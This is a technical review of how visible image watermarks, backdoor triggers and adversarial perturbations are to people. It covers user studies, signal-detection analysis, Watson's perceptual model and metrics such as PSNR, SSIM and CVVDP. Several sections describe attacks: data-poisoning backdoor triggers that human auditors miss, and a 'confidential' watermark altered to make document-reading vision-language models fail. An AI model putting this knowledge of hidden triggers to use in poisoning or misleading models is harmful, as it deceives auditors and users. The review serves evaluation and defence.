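Enlarging the picture itself can have a similar effect. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images*, hid 32,768 bits in pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 240 times SynthID-O's payload. They saw no difference at normal size. When they magnified the pictures, traces appeared in some of them, mainly along the borders of the blocks their program divides an image into. They attribute the traces to their test pictures, which they had scaled up from smaller ones, leaving large smooth areas. They may be right, but people often upscale pictures, and the straight borders of the blocks are easy to see.

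Texture usually hides a mark, but not always. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), who introduced WAM in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, found that their mark can still be visible as a repeating pattern in bright or textured areas that are large enough, such as animal fur. The pattern probably stands out in fur because fur is irregular.

The last two reports rest on the designers' own inspection of their pictures. Such inspection can show that a mark is visible, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary viewers would notice it.

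### Other evidence from viewers

Meta has also collected viewers' judgements, but has published them only indirectly. Souček and colleagues used a model trained on data from an internal user study to predict how visible nine watermarks would be to someone comparing each marked picture with its original. They used 1,000 pictures that Meta's image generator had made from Google's prompts. One just-noticeable difference (JND) here means that 75% of observers would notice the difference.

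| Watermark | Maker | Payload in bits | Place in Google's test with raters | Visibility predicted by Meta, in JNDs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SynthID-O | Google | 136 | 1st | – |
| Video Seal 1.0 | Meta | 256 | 2nd | 0.45 |
| InvisMark | Microsoft | 100 | 3rd | 0.26 |
| WAM | Meta | 32 | 4th | 0.95 |
| TrustMark-P | Adobe | 100 | 5th to 7th | 0.19 |
| Video Seal 0.0 | Meta | 96 | 5th to 7th | 1.07 |
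| TrustMark-Q | Adobe | 100 | 5th to 7th | 1.66 |
| StegaStamp | UC Berkeley | 100 | 8th | – |
| Pixel Seal | Meta | 256 | – | 0.34 |

Google and Meta mostly agree on how the watermarks rank by visibility. Both found Video Seal 1.0 and InvisMark less visible than WAM. Both also found WAM less visible than Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q, although those two do well on common computed scores. They disagree about whether Video Seal 1.0 or InvisMark is less visible, and much more about TrustMark-P, which Meta's model rates as the least visible of all. The disagreements might be because Google's raters had no original to compare with, or because the two companies used different pictures. Meta's numbers are also predictions, and a model can be wrong about kinds of watermark that were rare in its training data.

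A mark made during generation needs a different test, because there is no unmarked original. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) describes such a mark, which alters the starting noise and the first few steps of generation. Ten participants each saw 200 generated pictures, half of them marked, and said whether each had a watermark. They were right 49.83% of the time. (Ten people with 200 answers each can average 49.80% or 49.85%, but not 49.83%, so a few answers may be missing.)

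With about 2,000 answers, the margin of error is roughly 2 points, without adjusting for repeated pictures and viewers, so these participants were close to guessing. But a participant who answered "no watermark" every time would also have scored 50%, however visible the mark was. The user study gives only the combined score, without the separate detection and false-alarm rates that would have revealed this.

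The participants also rated quality from 1 to 5, and marked pictures averaged 3.33 while unmarked ones averaged 3.15. The ratings give no sign that the watermark lowered quality, and the small advantage for marked pictures may just come from differences between the pictures in each half. For this kind of watermark, the quality ratings may be the more useful result, since a buyer would be more likely to notice a worse picture than a pattern on top of it.

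Older tests are weak evidence about current watermarks, partly because the older marks carried much less data. In the 2018 test by Kim and colleagues, the mark that ten experts scored at 4.9 had no payload, and the version with a six-bit payload scored 4.6. Of the two earlier methods they compared, the one without a payload scored 4.8 and the one with six bits scored 4.4.

### When the maker runs the test

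All these testers had built at least one of the watermarks they tested, and bias is more likely in how they designed the tests than in the results they counted. Google's outside raters saw marked and unmarked pictures under the same conditions, and an engineer could hardly have influenced 10,000 answers. But the engineers chose the prompts, the picture size, the question, and the rule for calling a mark invisible. They also ran the rival methods at default settings, after spending years refining SynthID against human judgements. SynthID's first place is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, particularly if its lead over second place is small.

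Results that go against the tester's interest are more convincing. Sander's and Wu's teams reported the patterns they saw, though they had good reason not to. In the paper announcing Pixel Seal, Meta published a table in which its own model rated Pixel Seal as more visible than marks from Adobe and Microsoft.

Google's tests of rival watermarks have the opposite bias from its tests of SynthID, since Google gains if other companies' marks look bad. Outsiders can check the rival results fairly easily by downloading the seven published methods, marking their own pictures and recruiting viewers. SynthID is harder to check because Google marks every image its generators make, which leaves outsiders without an unmarked version for comparison. A partner with access to SynthID-O could run a proper test, using its own logos and drawings and a limit set in advance.

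## How often people notice triggers, patches and perturbations

People notice most published triggers and perturbations, including many that their designers call invisible. The main evidence is the study by Liu and colleagues. It has an advantage over the watermark tests because the researchers were testing other people's attacks.

### Twenty attacks and 30,369 answers

Ten of the twenty attacks make an ordinary model misread an image, and the other ten use a backdoor. Some attacks have more than one version, so there are 23 versions in all. Liu and colleagues applied them to six image collections: ImageNet (varied photographs), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of animals and vehicles), German traffic signs, house numbers from Google Street View, and two sets of digits on added backgrounds.

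Over six weeks, computer science students returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 answers, split almost evenly between the three tests. Some of the students had studied machine learning, so the group was probably better at noticing altered images than the public would be. The table gives the share of images the students called "different" when shown beside the original, or "suspicious" when shown alone.

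| What participants saw | Beside the original | Alone, after three clean examples | Alone, no examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All altered images | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Patches | 92.7% | 89.0% | about 90% |
| Noise that serves as a trigger | 70–80% | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Noise that fools an ordinary model | 62.0% | 49.4% | 54–61% |
| Whole-image changes | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
| "Nashville" filter | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
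| WaNet, a slight warp | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Unaltered images | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

When they saw an altered image beside the original, participants noticed 17 of the attacks more than 70% of the time, and 11 of those more than 85% of the time.

Participants noticed patches most often. The most visible patch was a square covering about 6% of the picture, which they reported in 98.9%, 99.1% and 98.6% of cases in the three tests. They noticed it just as often without the original image for comparison, presumably because a patterned square on a bird is clearly out of place.

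One of the patches, a mug, represents an object that an attacker could carry in front of a camera. Liu and colleagues pasted it in digitally, so their figures are weak evidence of how often people would notice a real mug or sticker in a photograph. A real object has the right shadows and edges, and it may arouse no suspicion if it also belongs in the scene.

Noise was harder to spot, but participants noticed it more often in triggers than in perturbations that fool ordinary models, probably because the triggers were stronger. Two of the three noise triggers changed a typical colour value by about 11 levels out of 255, while the perturbations changed it by 2 to 8.

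Whole-image changes, especially the Nashville filter, had the largest drop in detectability when viewers could not compare the image with the original. Without the original, the filter's d′ was between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on which percentage belongs to which test. Either value is below one just-noticeable difference.

### Whether viewers detect more without examples

Participants without clean examples flagged more of the altered images, but also more of the unaltered ones. Liu and colleagues had expected them to catch fewer altered images, and concluded that the result refuted the view that people who don't know the data are likely to miss attacks. The full calculation suggests that these participants caught more altered images only because they were more willing to call images suspicious.

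| | With examples | Without examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered images called suspicious | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Unaltered images called suspicious | 12.46% | 23.70% |
| d′ | 0.31 − (−1.15) = 1.46 | 0.46 − (−0.72) = 1.18 |
| Criterion c (higher means more reluctant to say "suspicious") | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Participants without examples were, if anything, slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones. They flagged 23.7% of the clean images and 68% of the altered ones. With a d′ of 1.46 and the same false-alarm rate, they would have caught 77% of the altered images.

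If these rates carried over to an audit of 10,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, an auditor with examples would catch 62 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 1,230 clean ones. Without examples, the auditor would catch 68 poisoned images but wrongly flag about 2,350 clean ones.

The fall in d′ may not be reliable, because the figures pool all the participants, collections and attacks, and pooling can make people look worse at a task than they are. Suppose, for example, that viewers have a d′ of 1.46 in each of two collections, but the clean images in one of them look odd. They flag 5% of the clean images in the ordinary collection and 43% in the odd one. With that d′, they catch 43% of the altered images in the first and 90% in the second. Averaged over both, their false-alarm rate is 24% and their detection rate is 66%, which gives a d′ of only 1.13.

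Those averages are close to what Liu and colleagues found without examples, and their false-alarm rates differed by about this much between ordinary photographs and digits set against patches of photographs. With examples, the rate for those digits fell from 48.8% to 30.3%, which narrowed the gap between the collections. Pooling could therefore explain part or even all of the fall from 1.46 to 1.18.

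Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in d′. If a tenth of the images were unaltered, as in the side-by-side test, each false-alarm rate is based on about 1,000 answers. The fall is then 0.28, with a margin of error of about 0.14 if all answers are treated as independent.

So the higher detection rate among viewers without examples is no evidence that they were better than the others. They may have been equally good or worse. Separate rates for each collection would help a lot to settle the question.

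### Image size and content

Computed scores ranked the attacks similarly in all six collections, but people's answers depended a good deal on the images. In the test with clean examples, Liu and colleagues compared three collections and found that small patches were harder to notice in ImageNet photographs than in tiny images. This is unsurprising, because a square of 4 by 4 pixels fills 1.6% of a 32 by 32 image but only 0.03% of a 224 by 224 one.

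Resizing the images for the test widened the gap, since such a square would be 16 pixels wide on the screen in a tiny image and less than 4 pixels wide in a photograph. The gap would be smaller for an auditor who looks at training images at their real size, and an auditor who zooms in on large photographs would be more likely to notice the square than these participants were.

The content of an image also affects how easily people notice a change. Noise was harder to see in ImageNet photographs, which are full of detail, and easy to see against a clean background such as a blue sky or a white wall. In one of the digit collections, which shows simple figures on a plain background, participants noticed most of the attacks at high rates, whatever the shape of the change. This agrees with what watermark designers report about flat areas.

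Size and content are hard to separate in this comparison, because the large images were also the detailed ones. People also rarely flagged clean ImageNet photographs as suspicious, so they may have been reluctant to flag altered ones too, which could explain some of the apparent advantage of large photographs.

### The warp trigger, tested twice

WaNet, the attack that people noticed least in both single-image tests, bends the image slightly and smoothly, like a picture printed on stretched cloth. When participants had clean examples, they called 17.8% of the warped images and 12.5% of the unaltered ones suspicious. Without examples, they flagged more of both, 32.6% and 23.7%, so the higher rate for warped images does not mean the warp became twice as visible.

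Those rates give a d′ of 0.23 with examples and 0.27 without, or about 57% correct in a forced choice. If the answers were split equally among the 23 attacks, each attack got about 400 per test, and the gap of 5 percentage points with examples is barely larger than chance could produce. When participants saw each image beside the original, they reported a difference for 28.5% of the warped images and 5.2% of the identical ones, so some participants could see the warp by direct comparison.

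*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) reports a test with human viewers as proof that its trigger is stealthy. Nguyen and Tran picked 25 traffic signs at random, made a warped copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They taught 40 people how the attack works, then asked them to judge whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They repeated the procedure for four older triggers, collecting 2,000 answers per trigger. The paper gives the results as shares of wrong answers, which the table below converts into detection and false-alarm rates.

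| Trigger | Altered images called altered | Genuine images called altered | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Second image blended in | 98.6% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Faint stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Fake reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| WaNet warp | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

WaNet was clearly the hardest to spot, but these viewers still judged 72% of the images correctly, and their d′ of 1.2 is more than one just-noticeable difference. The paper's title nevertheless calls the warp imperceptible. Nguyen and Tran note that viewers missed 38.6% of the warped images and call this "not far away" from the 50% of random guessing. But random guessers would also have called half of the genuine signs altered, and these viewers did so only 17.4% of the time.

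For patches, the two studies agree: detection was around 90% in both. For WaNet they disagree, and in an unexpected direction, since the designers' own test made the trigger look far more visible than the independent one did. Several differences between the tests could explain this:

- The designers' participants knew that they were looking for a warp, while the students had only a general instruction to pick out suspicious images.
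- Every sign appeared in both versions, so viewers could compare them from memory.
- Traffic signs are a hard case for a warp, because everybody knows that a round sign is round. The two warped images that viewers caught most often were a circle that wasn't quite circular and a sign with a slightly curved edge.
- A person can see a slight bend and not think it suspicious.

Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The low figure seems the better guide for an auditor who doesn't know which trigger to expect, and the high figure for one who does.

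In the designers' test, viewers called 2.6% of the genuine signs altered after training on the stripes, and 17.4% of the same signs altered after training on the warp. People looking for a subtle change may report one that isn't there, so each trigger needs its own false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues have only one rate per test for all their attacks, which is another reason to treat the d′ values for single attacks as rough.

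### How faint noise has to be

Liu and colleagues concluded that their default limit of 8 levels is too high for noise to go unnoticed. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that still fools the model, typically changed images by about 2 levels. Participants who saw the altered image beside the original reported a difference 23.3% of the time, the lowest rate for any attack in that test.

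*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a more direct test of perturbation strength. The researchers recruited 330 people online, showed each of them 50 bird images one at a time, and asked whether each image had been perturbed. The images were ten photographs in five versions each, one untouched and the others changed by up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Beforehand, participants saw an example of the strongest noise and one of the weakest, each with an untouched image.

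People did poorly at identifying images with changes of 1 or 2 levels. They identified most of the images with changes of 4 levels and more than 80% of those with changes of 8.

That last figure is well above the students' 49% to 62% on noise attacks. The bird test was easier, partly because its participants knew what the noise looked like and saw the same bird five times, so they could compare versions from memory. Many bird photographs also have a plain sky or a blurred background, where noise is easier to see. The students' average includes some very faint attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

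In both studies, noise became noticeable well below the 8 levels that attack designers commonly allow. In small photographs, most people may miss noise of 2 levels but will probably notice noise of 4. These numbers might not apply to large, smooth pictures, or to watermarks, whose patterns may be coarser and more regular than this noise.

### Triggers made by image generators

Attack designers have since started using image generators, which can build a trigger into a picture as they make it. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger of this kind that targets people who enlarge a small training set with generated images. The poisoned images keep their correct labels.

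Twenty people who had been told what triggers typically look like tried to pick the poisoned image from groups of five. They were shown 200 groups from each of three collections. On average, they were wrong 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with each person judging every group, which would give 4,000 answers per collection.

This many answers allow a fairly tight limit on how often viewers saw the trigger. If they see it in a share *s* of the groups and guess in the rest, they will be right in *s* + (1 − *s*)/5 of all groups. They were right in 19.8%, and the upper end of the 95% margin is about 20.5%, which puts *s* below 1%. The limit would be somewhat higher if the calculation allowed for the same people having judged the same groups.

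Taken at face value, the results show that this trigger is much harder to see than anything in the 2022 study. It worked on models trained on the poisoned data about 72% of the time, averaged over six datasets.

Still, people who paid no attention would also have been wrong 80% of the time. Results for a visible trigger, such as a patch, would help show whether participants were trying, but Xiang and colleagues report none. The briefing may also have made participants less accurate, if it taught them to look for squares, stripes and grain that this trigger doesn't have. Xiang and colleagues say that the flaws in generated images make triggers harder to identify, so the result may not hold for ordinary photographs.

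*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes an attack that poisons training images with a logo, so that an image generator later adds the logo to its pictures even when nobody requests it. Each evaluator saw 25 poisoned and 25 original images one at a time and flagged those that looked manipulated. The researchers repeated the procedure with a "pasted" set for comparison, which can also show whether evaluators were paying attention.

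The logo is in plain view, perhaps on a cup or a shirt, so an evaluator who passes the image may have seen the logo and thought it looked natural, as with the Nashville filter.

### Influence without a report

All these tests depend on what people say they see. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether a perturbation can sway people's choices.

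Their fourth experiment is the clearest. Participants saw two versions of a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck, such as a photograph of an omelette. One version had a perturbation that pushes image-recognition models towards "cat", and the other had one that pushes them towards "truck". Participants could look at the two versions side by side for as long as they liked. In some blocks of trials they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck.

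The design is good, even though the question is silly. A viewer who always prefers the sharper or less noisy version will give the same answer to both questions, and so will agree with the models half the time. A viewer can only do better than that across both questions if their choice depends on the direction of the perturbation.

The 389 participants did slightly better, agreeing with the models in 52% of trials when the perturbation changed no colour value by more than 2 levels. A model that had played no part in designing the perturbations agreed in 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the strength of the perturbation, up to 16 levels, and also appeared in two companion experiments with 389 and 396 participants.

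Only a large experiment can detect an effect as small as 2 percentage points. By the formula for forced choices, a tester needs about 3,860 trials for an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 52%. Each participant in this experiment completed 96 real trials across four strengths. If the trials were divided equally, the weakest strength got about 9,300 in total. A typical test of a watermark or trigger would have missed the effect.

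Veerabadran and colleagues did not establish that the perturbations went unnoticed, so the experiments don't show that people were influenced by something they couldn't see. In a control experiment for one of the companion studies, people found the image with the working perturbation more distorted than the comparison image, which carried a mirrored copy of the same perturbation. A further analysis indicated that participants hadn't based their choices on the distortion, but they could still have seen the perturbation.

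Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, examined earlier claims that people and models agree about adversarial images. They found the agreement weak and highly variable. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and it dropped almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. They mostly studied other kinds of image, often with obvious alterations, so their result doesn't refute the later experiments, but it does show how much such findings can depend on the experiment's design.

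The experiments show that noticing a perturbation is different from being influenced by it. In the bird test, people spotted more than 80% of the images with changes of 8 levels. Yet people made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them single images with changes of up to 16 levels and asked what was in them. A perturbation can therefore be easy to see but barely change what people think the picture shows. One that few people would report can also shift their choice between two near-identical pictures by a couple of percentage points.

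This kind of influence is probably not a concern for most watermarks, since nobody designs them to push an image towards "cat" or "truck". But a company that wants to claim a mark has no effect on viewers would have to test whether the mark changes their choices, not just whether they notice it.

### A watermark that people read normally and programs do not

The latest of these studies, *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026), concerns watermarks that are meant to be seen, such as the word "confidential" that many offices print in grey across every page of a document. It showed that someone can alter the pixels inside the letters so that an AI system misreads the page. The letters cover about 8% of the page and keep their shape and position, and nothing outside them changes.

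Han and colleagues tested the altered watermark on two models that answer questions about documents, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. On questions the models had answered correctly from the clean page, it made Qwen2.5-VL fail 96.8% of the time and InternVL2.5 71.9% of the time. An ordinary watermark made them fail 4.0% and 8.9% of the time.

Fifteen volunteers then rated 200 pages each, for 3,000 ratings in all. Each volunteer saw only one version of any page, without knowing which, and could zoom in for as long as they liked. They said whether they could read all the original text, numbers and symbols on the page, and whether they could read at least one complete copy of the watermark.

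| Version of the page | Whole document readable | Watermark readable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No watermark | 744 of 750 (99.2%) | – |
| Ordinary watermark | 738 of 750 (98.4%) | 717 of 750 (95.6%) |
| Altered to mislead Qwen2.5-VL | 734 of 750 (97.9%) | 711 of 750 (94.8%) |
| Altered to mislead InternVL2.5 | 732 of 750 (97.6%) | 707 of 750 (94.3%) |

The alteration reduced the document's readability by less than 1 percentage point compared with an ordinary watermark. If the ratings were independent, the 90% interval for the larger of the two losses would run from about −0.4 to 2.0 points, so a big loss is unlikely. But the ratings come from only fifteen people, and Han and colleagues do not claim equivalence because they had only totals and could not account for repeated ratings by the same person. The volunteers also only reported whether they could read the page, and were not asked to copy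 out any of it.

More importantly for an inspector, nobody asked the volunteers whether the watermark looked odd, and it may well have. In a related set of 200 pages, the typical change inside the letters was about 31 levels for one model and 51 for the other, several times the strength at which people spotted noise in the bird photographs. A volunteer could have seen blotchy letters, read them easily and truthfully answered "yes" to both questions.

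An office worker is even less likely to object, because they expect to see a grey "confidential" across the page. To object, they would have to know what the ordinary version looks like and have a reason to compare the two.

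## Predicting visibility from models of the eye and image metrics

Tests with viewers take days, so designers cannot run one after each of the hundreds of thousands of adjustments made in training an embedder. They rely on formulas instead. Some are models of the eye, which estimate, before a mark is added, how much each part of a picture can change without viewers noticing. Others are image metrics, which usually compare the marked picture with the original and give a single score. These formulas are fairly good at ranking fainter and stronger versions of the same mark, but much worse at comparing marks of different shapes.

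### What the eye misses

Whether people see a pattern depends heavily on how fine it is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark repeats that fit into one degree of the field of view. In good light, people are most sensitive to patterns of roughly 3 to 5 cycles per degree. Coarser patterns need more contrast to be visible, and finer ones need much more. Beyond about 50 or 60 cycles per degree, people see only an even grey.

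At the ITU's standard viewing distance, 60 pixels span one degree of visual angle. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel repeats every 2 pixels, so it has 30 cycles per degree and is hard to see when faint. If a program computes that pattern at 256 by 256 pixels and stretches it sixfold, it repeats every 12 pixels and has 5 cycles per degree, close to where people are most sensitive. This is probably a large part of why stretched marks are easier to see. Halving the viewing distance has a similar effect, because it reduces 30 cycles per degree to 15.

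Background brightness also matters, because the eye responds more to proportions than to amounts. A candle is conspicuous in a dark room and hardly noticeable in sunlight. (Pixel values already allow for part of this, since image files space the dark levels more closely than the bright ones.)

Finally, texture hides changes, an effect known as masking. It is strongest when the texture and the added pattern have similar fineness and direction. Faint vertical stripes would be harder to find on a picket fence than on a wall, and harder to find on the fence than horizontal stripes.

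### Watson's model, one coefficient at a time

The vision scientist Andrew Watson combined these effects in a model he published in 1993 for image compression. Watermark designers began using it within a few years. *Double Sided Watermark Embedding and Detection with Perceptual Analysis* (Zhong and Huang, 2006) describes the version below, which deals only with brightness.

The model divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does. Each block is a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from flat grey through broad ripples to a fine checkerboard. The weight of each pattern is called its coefficient. The model estimates how far each coefficient can change before people see a difference.

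1. Start with a base threshold *t* for the pattern. Experimenters found these thresholds by showing people the patterns and recording the smallest coefficient that they could see.
2. Correct for brightness. If *B* is the block's average brightness and *M* the whole picture's, the threshold becomes *L* = *t* × (*B*/*M*)^0.649.
3. Correct for texture. If the block already contains an amount *x* of the pattern, the final threshold is the larger of *L* and |*x*|^0.7 × *L*^0.3.

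Suppose one pattern has a base threshold of 5 and the picture's average brightness is 100. In a block with a brightness of 200, step 2 multiplies the threshold by 2^0.649, or about 1.57, raising it to 7.8. If the block is smooth and its coefficient is only 2, step 3 leaves the threshold at 7.8. If the block is textured and its coefficient is 40, step 3 raises it to 40^0.7 × 7.8^0.3, or about 24.5.

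| Block | Coefficient already there | Threshold after step 2 | Final threshold | Largest change to a pixel, in levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright and smooth | 2 | 7.8 | 7.8 | about 2 |
| Bright and textured | 40 | 7.8 | 24.5 | about 6 |
| Dark and smooth | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | about 1 |
| Dark and textured | 40 | 3.2 | 18.7 | about 5 |

For most of the 64 patterns, changing the coefficient changes individual pixels by up to about a quarter as much, and the last column is based on this ratio. In this example, texture affects the allowance more than brightness does, tripling it in the bright block and raising it almost sixfold in the dark one.

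### From thresholds to a visibility map

Zhong and Huang move each coefficient up or down by its threshold multiplied by one overall strength. Neural embedders usually produce a residual in pixels, so their designers need a visibility map with a value for each pixel.

Souček and colleagues use such a map in Pixel Seal:

marked picture = *x* + α × *w* × *J*(*x*)

Here *x* is the original image, *w* the pattern from the embedder, α the overall strength and *J*(*x*) the map. The map comes from a fixed formula and needs no training. Its values lie between 0 and 1, high along edges and low in flat areas.

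When Souček and colleagues trained a version without the map, the mark's predicted visibility on 100 photographs rose from 0.44 to 1.34 just-noticeable differences (JNDs). But the map can only shrink changes, so the version without it also had a stronger mark, with a typical change about 1.6 times as large. Some of the map's benefit therefore comes from making the whole mark fainter, and the comparison does not show how much comes from placing the mark where it is harder to see.

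One weakness of visibility maps is that they estimate visibility at each place separately, while people can recognise a pattern that extends over many places. Sander and colleagues use such a map for WAM, which may be why its watermark can show in fur. The map tends to allow large changes there because fur is full of texture, but the texture does not hide the regular spacing between the changes.

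Marks also spread across edges. Suppose a roof crosses one corner of an 8-by-8 block and the rest of the block is sky. The roof gives the block large coefficients, so Watson's third step allows large changes. But each of the 64 patterns covers the whole block, so the changes will appear in the sky too.

To limit the spill that stretching causes, Souček and colleagues compute the map at the picture's full size and apply it after stretching. They also moved much of the training to larger pictures and report fewer visible artefacts as a result. The predicted visibility hardly changed, at 0.44 JNDs against 0.45. Either the improvement was small, or the visibility model detects such artefacts poorly.

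Another weakness is that Pixel Seal's map has only one value per pixel, which applies equally to red, green and blue. The map therefore doesn't distinguish between making a grey pixel slightly lighter, by raising all three colours by 3 levels, and tinting it, by raising red by 3 and lowering blue by 3. In a black-and-white photograph, a broad tint may be much more conspicuous. Gowal and colleagues found that the choice of colour space, which affects how a program divides a change between brightness and colour, matters most for black-and-white pictures and those with few colours or low contrast.

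### PSNR, and what an average hides

Most watermarking papers report PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes over all the colour values in the picture. A higher PSNR means a smaller average change, and halving every change adds 6 decibels (dB).

| Change | MSE | PSNR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every value changed by 1 | 1 | 48.1 dB |
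| Every value changed by 2 | 4 | 42.1 dB |
| Every value changed by 8 | 64 | 30.1 dB |
| A 4-by-4 patch changed by 128, in a 224-by-224 picture | 5.2 | 41.0 dB |
| The same patch in a 32-by-32 picture | 256 | 24.0 dB |

In the larger picture, the patch gets almost the same PSNR as noise of 2 levels everywhere, because the other 50,160 pixels are unchanged and bring the average change down. Over the patch alone, PSNR would be 6 dB. People mostly missed the 2-level noise in the test with bird photographs, whereas a square 128 levels darker than its surroundings is far easier to see.

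PSNR also doesn't depend on where a change is. Zhong and Huang show that this puts designers who use a model of the eye at a disadvantage. For example, a designer could change two coefficients by 2 each, or change one in a smooth area by 1 and one in a textured area by 3. A simple detector that averages the changes gets a signal of 2 either way. The mean squared change is 4 for the equal version and 5 for the version based on the eye, so the second version's PSNR is about 1 dB lower even though it is better hidden.

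### SSIM, LPIPS, FLIP and CVVDP

SSIM, the structural similarity index, takes more account of the surroundings. It compares the two pictures through a small window that slides across them, and calculates for each position

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance (how much the pixels differ from that average), and σₓᵧ is the covariance (how closely the two pictures vary together). C₁ and C₂ are constants that keep the formula stable in dark or flat areas, and C₂ is normally 58.5. Identical pictures score 1.

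The SSIM formula partly accounts for masking. Random noise of 2 levels up or down has a variance of 4. In a perfectly flat window, this noise lowers SSIM to 58.5/62.5, or 0.936. In a strongly textured window with a variance of 1,000, it lowers SSIM only to 0.998.

But SSIM's final score averages all the windows, so it has the same problem with patches as PSNR. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the BadNets square scored 0.953 and the simplest adversarial noise scored 0.928. The square's higher score implies that it is harder to see, but participants noticed patches much more often than noise.

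LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two pictures through a neural network trained to recognise images and measures how much the network's internal activity differs between them. Its weights are fitted to people's judgements about which of two damaged patches looks more like the original. Identical pictures score 0. Gowal and colleagues warn that learned metrics are biased towards the kind of picture their developers used, usually ordinary photographs, so a good LPIPS score is weaker evidence for a logo than for a landscape.

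Two newer metrics model the viewer more explicitly. FLIP, a computed version of the flicker test, estimates the differences people see when they flip between two pictures in the same place. Lower scores mean smaller visible differences. ColorVideoVDP (CVVDP) models sensitivity to patterns in both brightness and colour, and takes the screen and viewing conditions into account. Its maximum score, 10, means no visible difference. In *MT-Mark*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) added CVVDP to the three older metrics to capture colour distortion better.

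*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports all five metrics for 25 image watermark settings. The metrics moved together when only the strength of a single watermark varied. Quadrupling the strength of Pixel Seal from its weakest setting lowered PSNR from 51.6 to 40.1 dB, raised FLIP from 0.016 to 0.051, and lowered CVVDP from 9.97 to 9.57.

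The two metrics could rank watermarks differently. WAM at twice its normal strength did better than TrustMark-Q on CVVDP (9.88 against 9.48) but much worse on FLIP (0.071 against 0.040). Kazempourradi and colleagues calculated FLIP on 60 pictures and CVVDP on only 32 of them, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a designer could make either watermark look better by reporting only one metric.

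### Metrics against Meta's model of viewers

In December 2025, Souček and colleagues set four metrics beside Meta's predictions of visibility, which are the JND scores in the last column below.

| Watermark | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | CVVDP | JND score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrustMark-P | 49.0 | 0.9908 | 0.0018 | 9.94 | 0.19 |
| InvisMark | 46.6 | 0.9823 | 0.0020 | 9.93 | 0.26 |
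| Pixel Seal | 48.9 | 0.9905 | 0.0013 | 9.87 | 0.34 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 48.7 | 0.9958 | 0.0012 | 9.84 | 0.45 |
| WAM | 41.4 | 0.9760 | 0.0344 | 9.72 | 0.95 |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 53.7 | 0.9989 | 0.0039 | 9.85 | 1.07 |
| MBRS | 46.3 | 0.9928 | 0.0049 | 9.54 | 1.59 |
| TrustMark-Q | 43.3 | 0.9886 | 0.0022 | 9.73 | 1.66 |
| CIN | 44.3 | 0.9894 | 0.0274 | 9.51 | 1.93 |
| *Rank agreement with the JND score* | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 | – |

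Video Seal 0.0 has the best PSNR by almost 5 dB and also the best SSIM, but its JND score is 1.07. TrustMark-P, with a PSNR of 49.0 dB, has a JND score of only 0.19. According to Souček and colleagues, Video Seal 0.0 leaves very visible artefacts in small areas, and averaging over the whole picture hides them. The 4-by-4 patch poses the same problem, but Video Seal 0.0 was designed to be invisible.

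The bottom row gives the rank correlation between each metric's ordering of the nine watermarks and the JND score's. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. SSIM's order is unrelated to the JND score's. With only nine watermarks, values below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance, so CVVDP is the only metric in the table that clearly agrees with the JND score.

However, the JND score is a prediction from a model trained on viewer data, so the 0.88 measures agreement between two models of vision. That agreement is encouraging, but both models could be wrong about the same kind of artefact. The JND score is also separate from Pixel Seal's visibility map, although papers call both "JND".

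CVVDP's ranking also depends on the pictures, and perhaps on the screen the testers assume. In Souček and colleagues' test, WAM and TrustMark-Q scored almost the same, at 9.72 and 9.73. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' test, at the default strengths, WAM scored 9.97 and TrustMark-Q scored 9.48.

### Metrics against people

Gowal and colleagues do not accept any metric as a substitute for human viewers. They use PSNR and SSIM mainly to compare versions of SynthID in the time between viewer tests.

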